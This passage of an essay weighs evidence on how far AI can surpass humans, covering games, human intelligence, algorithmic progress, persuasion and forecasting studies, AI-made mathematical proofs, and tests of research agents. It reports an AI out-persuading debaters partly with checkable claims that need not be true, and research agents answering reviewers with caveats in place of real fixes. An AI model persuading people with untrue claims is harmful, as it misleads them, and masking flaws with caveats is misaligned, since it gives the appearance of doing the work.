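- ten times as much training could replace about fifteen times as much searching during a game

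Jones's curves show a real capability ceiling set by the game, but no sign of anything special about human level. In games as rich as chess and Go, perfect play turned out to be far enough above human play for machines to become much better than the best human players.

Cannell's objection to AlphaZero, described earlier, is that Go is such a small world that a tiny network can master it with enough practice, so success at Go would be weak evidence about science or politics. He is right about the practice, but his claim about the tiny network goes too far, because AlphaGo Zero's network was more than 2,000 Elo points weaker without search.

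If Jones's sevenfold rule held from a 9×9 board to a 19×19 one, perfect play would need 7¹⁰, or nearly 300 million, times as much computation. This suggests that perfect play in the real world would take an infeasible amount of computation, but also that extra computation would keep improving performance for much longer before it reached a ceiling. Chess programs show that AI can beat people without playing perfectly.

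Games also give a program fast and certain feedback, which original science rarely does. So Jones's figure of 500 points for each tenfold increase in computing power probably doesn't apply to work where feedback is slow or expensive, even if the general pattern does.

### People with similar brains

Humans are a different kind of evidence, because some achieve far more than others with almost the same hardware. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted scientists' publications and found that the number of authors with *n* papers fell roughly as 1/*n*². For every 100 people with one paper, about 25 had two and one had ten.

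Brain size explains little of the difference in intelligence between people. Studies that compare brain scans with intelligence tests usually find a correlation of about 0.2 to 0.3, so someone with a brain a tenth larger than average scores perhaps three or four IQ points higher. If computing power alone determined ability, Albert Einstein should have been unremarkable, because his brain weighed about 1,230 grams, slightly less than the average man's.

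Small advantages can multiply. The physicist William Shockley argued in 1957 that publishing research depends on about eight abilities in a row, including finding a good problem, recognising a useful result and knowing when to stop. A scientist who is 50% better than a colleague at each of them produces

1.5⁸ ≈ 26 times as much

A machine could likewise gain from moderate improvements in several skills, without a much larger network, or fail because a weakness in one of the eight holds back the others.

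Output is an imperfect measure of ability, though. A famous scientist gets better students, more money and more readers, which makes the next success easier. Luck, an early start and decades of concentration on one subject also matter. Some of the difference between Einstein and an ordinary physicist would probably remain after allowing for all this, but nobody can say how much.

People also disagree about what differences in human intelligence imply for machines. Cannell has suggested that intelligence varies mainly because harmful mutations keep appearing. A genius would then be someone with unusually few of them, close to the best that the human design allows. He also thinks that intelligence levels off at the top, because about 100 billion people have lived and he still doesn't believe that von Neumann was ten times as good as Einstein. A critic offered other explanations, such as helpful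 mutations that haven't yet spread, or trade-offs between intelligence and other traits. In those cases, engineers could take whatever separates a genius from everyone else further in machines.

Even if Cannell is right, the evidence comes from 100 billion people with nearly the same brain design and the same limits on size, energy and lifespan. It may show where human brains level off, but it can't show where a machine without those limits would.

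### Better algorithms

Einstein may have differed from most people partly in making better use of the same computation, and AI researchers look for such improvements in software. In chess, for example, a LessWrong writer called hippke slowed down a modern program in 2020 to simulate old hardware, and estimated that it could have matched the world champion on an ordinary desktop computer in 1994. IBM needed a supercomputer to do this in 1997.

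For AI in general, researchers estimate how much less computation or money a fixed result takes each year. Genewein and colleagues collect several figures:

| What researchers measured | Improvement per year |
|---|---|
| Computation to train a model to a fixed level, older estimates | 3 times |
| The same for modern models, 2025 estimate | 6 times |
| Computation to run open models at a fixed level, 2025 estimate | about 3 times |
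| Price of running a model at a fixed level, 2025 estimate | 5 to 10 times |
| The same, 2026 estimate | 13 times |

Prices have fallen faster than the computation required because they also reflect cheaper hardware, more efficient services and competition between sellers. Over five years, a threefold yearly gain in training efficiency multiplies effective compute by 243, and a sixfold gain multiplies it by about 7,800. Under the scaling law above, the error would fall by 24% in the first case and 36% in the second. So even a large disagreement about the yearly rate makes only a moderate difference to the error, unless better algorithms change the scaling law.

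The difference is much larger for cost. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and software together could cut the cost of computing a fixed AI task to a quarter or less each year. At a fourfold annual drop, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $240,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. Many individuals could then afford projects on the scale of the Navier–Stokes run, even if models became no more capable.

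The source of the gains in training is less clear. Genewein and colleagues credit many small improvements more than a few breakthroughs. But Hans Gundlach and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). An earlier estimate had put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. When they tested the main innovations on small models and added estimates for the rest, they could account for less than 100-fold, or about 1.5 times a year. Most of the missing gain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage over the older design grows with the amount of computation.

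If this is right, multiplying the gains from algorithms and chips as though they were independent is misleading, because much of the progress in algorithms helps only people who have a lot of chips. It would also mean that a better algorithm can make the error fall faster with each increase in computation, as well as save a fixed share of the computation. With an exponent of 0.05, halving the error takes about a million times as much computation. With 0.06 it takes about 100,000 times as much, and with 0.10 about 1,000 times.

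## How far AI has already passed the best humans

Games have fixed rules and a clear winner, so a machine could be unbeatable at Go and still have little room to outperform people at ordinary work. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would have little room to do so in persuasion and forecasting, and researchers have now tested it against skilled people in both. Mathematics is a third test, because good mathematicians have tried and failed for decades to solve some of its open problems.

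### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 7,000 participants. In the first three, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI arguing about it, and then rated it again. The chats typically lasted about 14 minutes. A control group chatted about something non-political, and the table gives the change in opinion minus the control group's change.

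| Persuader | Change in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters had a lot of help. They voted on which policies to argue about, did about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them, and could look up what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They improved slightly, perhaps only by chance, but still did worse than the AI. The researchers estimated that none of the 275 people in the first two experiments matched the AI's average.

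Elite debaters beat random members of the public by 3.6 points, and the AI beat the uncoached debaters by 4.6 points. So the best people in this setting were far from the limit of persuasiveness.

The AI won mainly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters, so its individual messages were about as persuasive as those of the best people. Persuaders who made more checkable claims in a conversation changed more minds, and the claims did not have to be true. The AI's lead might disappear in spoken conversation, where a person talking at 150 words a minute would say nearly 240 words in 95 seconds.

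The fourth experiment tested behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, three times as much as the canvassers, who raised it by 7 pence. However, giving away part of a pound is only a mild case of acting against one's own interests.

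The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The difference in donations was gone after about four and a half months. A campaign could repeat the conversations, but it would have to get people to take part without pay.

AI's lead in persuasion is recent. Earlier systems were no more persuasive than people on average, and one was less persuasive than the professional debaters it faced. Hackenburg and colleagues mostly report averages over several models, which makes it hard to tell whether the lead is still growing.

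### Forecasting

Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes the main contest between human and AI forecasters. Bots and professionals answer the same questions about politics, science and technology before anyone knows the outcomes. In early 2025, Wilson and Bash compared bots from 34 makers with ten professionals. The professionals answered 100 of the bots' 424 questions and won easily. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that the professionals had a large lead in each of the first four tournaments. It warns that most claims of parity come from tests on questions whose answers were already known, and that nobody has reliably reproduced those results on live questions.

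By the fifth tournament, AI had nearly caught up with professional forecasters. Metaculus (2026) had 173 bots answer 297 questions between January and April 2026, and the professionals still scored higher. In August, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) extended the trend to July and added an allowance for the search tools and other software used with a model. It estimated that the best AI would score about 31 points, against 36 for the top professionals, and would match them in about six months. The 31 is an extrapolation, and the allowance came from an estimate that was already nine months old. But several people in the field thought the allowance was too small, and a few leading human forecasters were no longer sure they could beat AI.

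If AI does pull ahead, the lead will be hard to see. Metaculus compares two forecasters by the probability each gave to what actually happened:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(first forecaster's probability ÷ second forecaster's probability)

In the earlier example of an event with a 70% chance, a rival who says 80% beats the perfect forecaster by 13 points if the event happens and loses by 41 if it doesn't. On average, the perfect forecaster wins by only 2.8 points a question.

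In Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026), the confidence intervals for the top ten bots are about 8.5 points wide, so a lead of 2.8 points could easily be luck. Narrowing the intervals to 2 points would take about 18 times as many questions, or more than 5,000. Forecasting is therefore the field where the evidence best fits the claim that little improvement is possible beyond human level, but also the field where a small lead would take longest to detect.

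### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics has much more visible room for progress. Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, and Thomas Bloom, who keeps a website of them, picked 68 conjectures that nobody had settled by August 2026 and whose solution would earn a human author a paper in a leading journal. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI models one attempt at each, with $300 and 72 hours of working time. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

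GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems and the other four models solved none. With more attempts and larger budgets, Astra solved five. One of the five dates from 1931 and concerns sets like 1, 2, 4, 8, in which every choice of numbers has a different total. Erdős asked whether the largest number in such a set of *n* numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best human constructions had brought the fraction down to 22%. Astra proved that it can be as small as one likes if the set is large enough. The cheaper of its two successful attempts cost $405 and took 27 hours.

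On 1 September, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) called such breakthroughs "real but still fairly uncommon". By 29 October, Epoch AI's tracking page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of the problems as solved, many of them by a single OpenAI release. Bloom had estimated that AI solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard before August. The list counts solutions by anyone, at any cost, so the rise from 2 to 17 does not show what one system achieved on equal terms, but the trend is clearly upward.

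That release, on 6 October, contained 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI gave its unreleased model about 4,000 problems, so the company claims some progress on 9% of them. OpenAI says the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues put very roughly at $100 to $1,000. Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

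The most celebrated result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the important zeros lie on one line, at 1/2. The model proved that none lies beyond 7/8. Nobody had previously ruled out zeros in a strip of any fixed width. The proof limits the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes below 10²⁴ to roughly 10²¹, while the full hypothesis would limit it to roughly 10¹².

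On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the full hypothesis with Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and that, by the next day, independent mathematicians had confirmed every step with several checking programs.

### What people have checked

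A Lean check shows that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but someone still has to confirm that this statement matches the original problem. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* (2026) reported on 25 November that nobody outside Alpöge's team had yet said they had confirmed this for the Riemann proof. James Maynard of Oxford was still 98% or 99% sure that the proof was correct.

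The 7/8 result is more certain. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition, which leaves little room for a mistake. Outsiders have also repeated the computer check. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) says that human experts have worked through the proof, unlike other recent AI proofs.

Other claims are much harder to assess. OpenAI's September proof on the Navier–Stokes equations passed its Lean check, but Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found different arguments in the code and the accompanying paper. The article also reports OpenAI's later claim to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework in physics, has a sound mathematical basis. OpenAI has kept that 1,147-page proof private while five physicists examine it.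 It has published its model's disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the widely held belief about hard logic puzzles described earlier, so experts can now study it.

*FT* (2026), 72news.ru's Russian summary of a Financial Times report, quotes the number theorist Dongryul Kim on OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture. Kim said the result had simplified his own work, but he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof. Nobody had finished checking it by late November.

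### How much of the credit belongs to AI

Solving an open problem doesn't prove that an AI is better than every human. People who solve open problems also succeed where everyone who tried before them failed. An old problem may also have become easy only recently, when somebody published the missing idea.

Something like this may have happened in August, when OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. OpenAI said at first that there had been no progress on the main problems for at least a decade. Scientific American reports that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

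People also contributed to the two results on the zeta function. Alexander Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł had developed some of the techniques behind the earlier one, according to *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026). For the full hypothesis, Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem, but he says Claude then "far outpaced" him. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI and shown it to colleagues months earlier. If his proof holds up, AI and an unaided person proved the hypothesis at about the same time.

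Human mathematicians can build on AI's results too. OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May was the first historically significant proof by an AI model, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that people improved on it substantially within weeks.

These cases are relevant to Lerchner's suggestion that AI can only recombine concepts that people have already formed. The mathematician Ana Caraiani told the Financial Times that the Riemann proof was largely a victory for human mathematics, because it relies on structures that people built. Terence Tao had said in March that mathematicians prize the problem partly because they expect its solution to need a new kind of mathematics or an unexpected connection. Nobody yet knows whether the 17 million lines contain either, and the answer will be better evidence about AI's ceiling than the proof's correctness is.

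### Research without a checker

Lean can check with certainty whether a proof is correct, so a model can keep trying until one passes. Most research has no such check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) tested how agents perform without one. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra money for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

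The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions much like the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets, took the weak results as evidence against the ideas, and dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as the human reviewers, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent.

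The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own methods. These biases probably didn't decide the outcome, since the AI reviewers never accepted the papers either. The small sample is a bigger limitation, because agents that could write an acceptable paper 30% of the time would still fail two attempts in a row 49% of the time. A repeat on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result, which makes occasional success less likely but doesn't rule it out. Both models are also older than Astra. Still, when this test took place, AI was worse than ordinary good researchers at choosing what to study and noticing when a project had failed.

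Adamczewski and Bloom raise a similar doubt about mathematics. Their test measures problem solving, but finding the right question is often harder. The mathematician Daniel Litt says it is often much harder to discover what the crucial intermediate results should be than to prove them.

### Measuring the distance above people

An AI can beat the best human by only a small margin, just as an athlete can break a world record by a hundredth of a second. None of these tests comes close to showing that AI can beat large groups of experts at nearly everything. Hackenburg and colleagues tested people one at a time, so a team of debaters with prepared replies might have done better.

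The mathematics can be put very roughly on the same scale. If each of the 372 results would have taken a specialist one year, the model did 372 person-years of work. If each of the 4,000 attempts took three hours, it needed about 12,000 hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, or 1.4 years in one continuous session. That is far faster and cheaper than specialists would have been. But Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence is tens of thousands of experts working for ten years, which is hundreds of times more work. The estimate of 372 person-years could be far too low, because many specialists had spent years on some of these problems and failed.

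Tests with a maximum score can't measure how far AI has passed the best humans. An AI that gets 1% of questions wrong has a 37% chance of full marks on a 100-question test, and one that gets one in a million wrong will almost always get full marks, so a single perfect score isn't enough to distinguish them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI turned to more open problems after its models had saturated its existing mathematics tests. Opinion ratings also have a maximum, which leaves less room to persuade people who already agree. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who started out fairly opposed to a policy and 3.7 among those who already tended to agree.

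One way round this is to convert a score into a number of people. If one expert has a chance *p* of solving a typical problem in a year, and an AI solves a share *s* of them, the number of experts working separately who would do as well is

equivalent number of experts = ln(1 − *s*) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 2%, the results are:

| Share of problems the AI solves | Equivalent number of experts |
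|---|---|
| 25% | 14 |
| 50% | 34 |
| 90% | 114 |
| 99% | 228 |
| 100% | no answer |

The last row shows the saturation problem again, so the set must always include problems that the AI can't yet solve. Researchers would do better to test groups of 1, 10 and 100 people than to trust the formula, because real experts talk to one another and some problems are much harder than others. Open problems alone don't allow a comparison with humans, because nobody knows how many years of effort each would take. A project called First Proof comes closer by using problems that mathematicians have solved but not published. In its second round, at least one of four AI systems got a passing grade on seven of the ten problems.

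Another option is to handicap the stronger side, as when a strong chess player starts without a queen. The size of the handicap needed for a tie shows how large the advantage is, even when the score has a maximum. Hackenburg and colleagues in effect did this when they slowed the AI down until it tied with the debaters. In mathematics, the equivalent would be to cut an AI's budget until it solved no more problems than a human team.

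Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a third approach, which sorts unsolved problems by how significant mathematicians think a solution would be. This would show whether AI is progressing to deeper problems or only solving more of the easier ones.

Work like that in the Kirgis study remains the hardest to measure. Grading one paper took an expert days, so the study covered only two. The method also works only if the authors understand the question better than the agent does. If the agent understood it better, its paper might look wrong or pointless to them, and the only fair test would be whether its predictions held up in later experiments.
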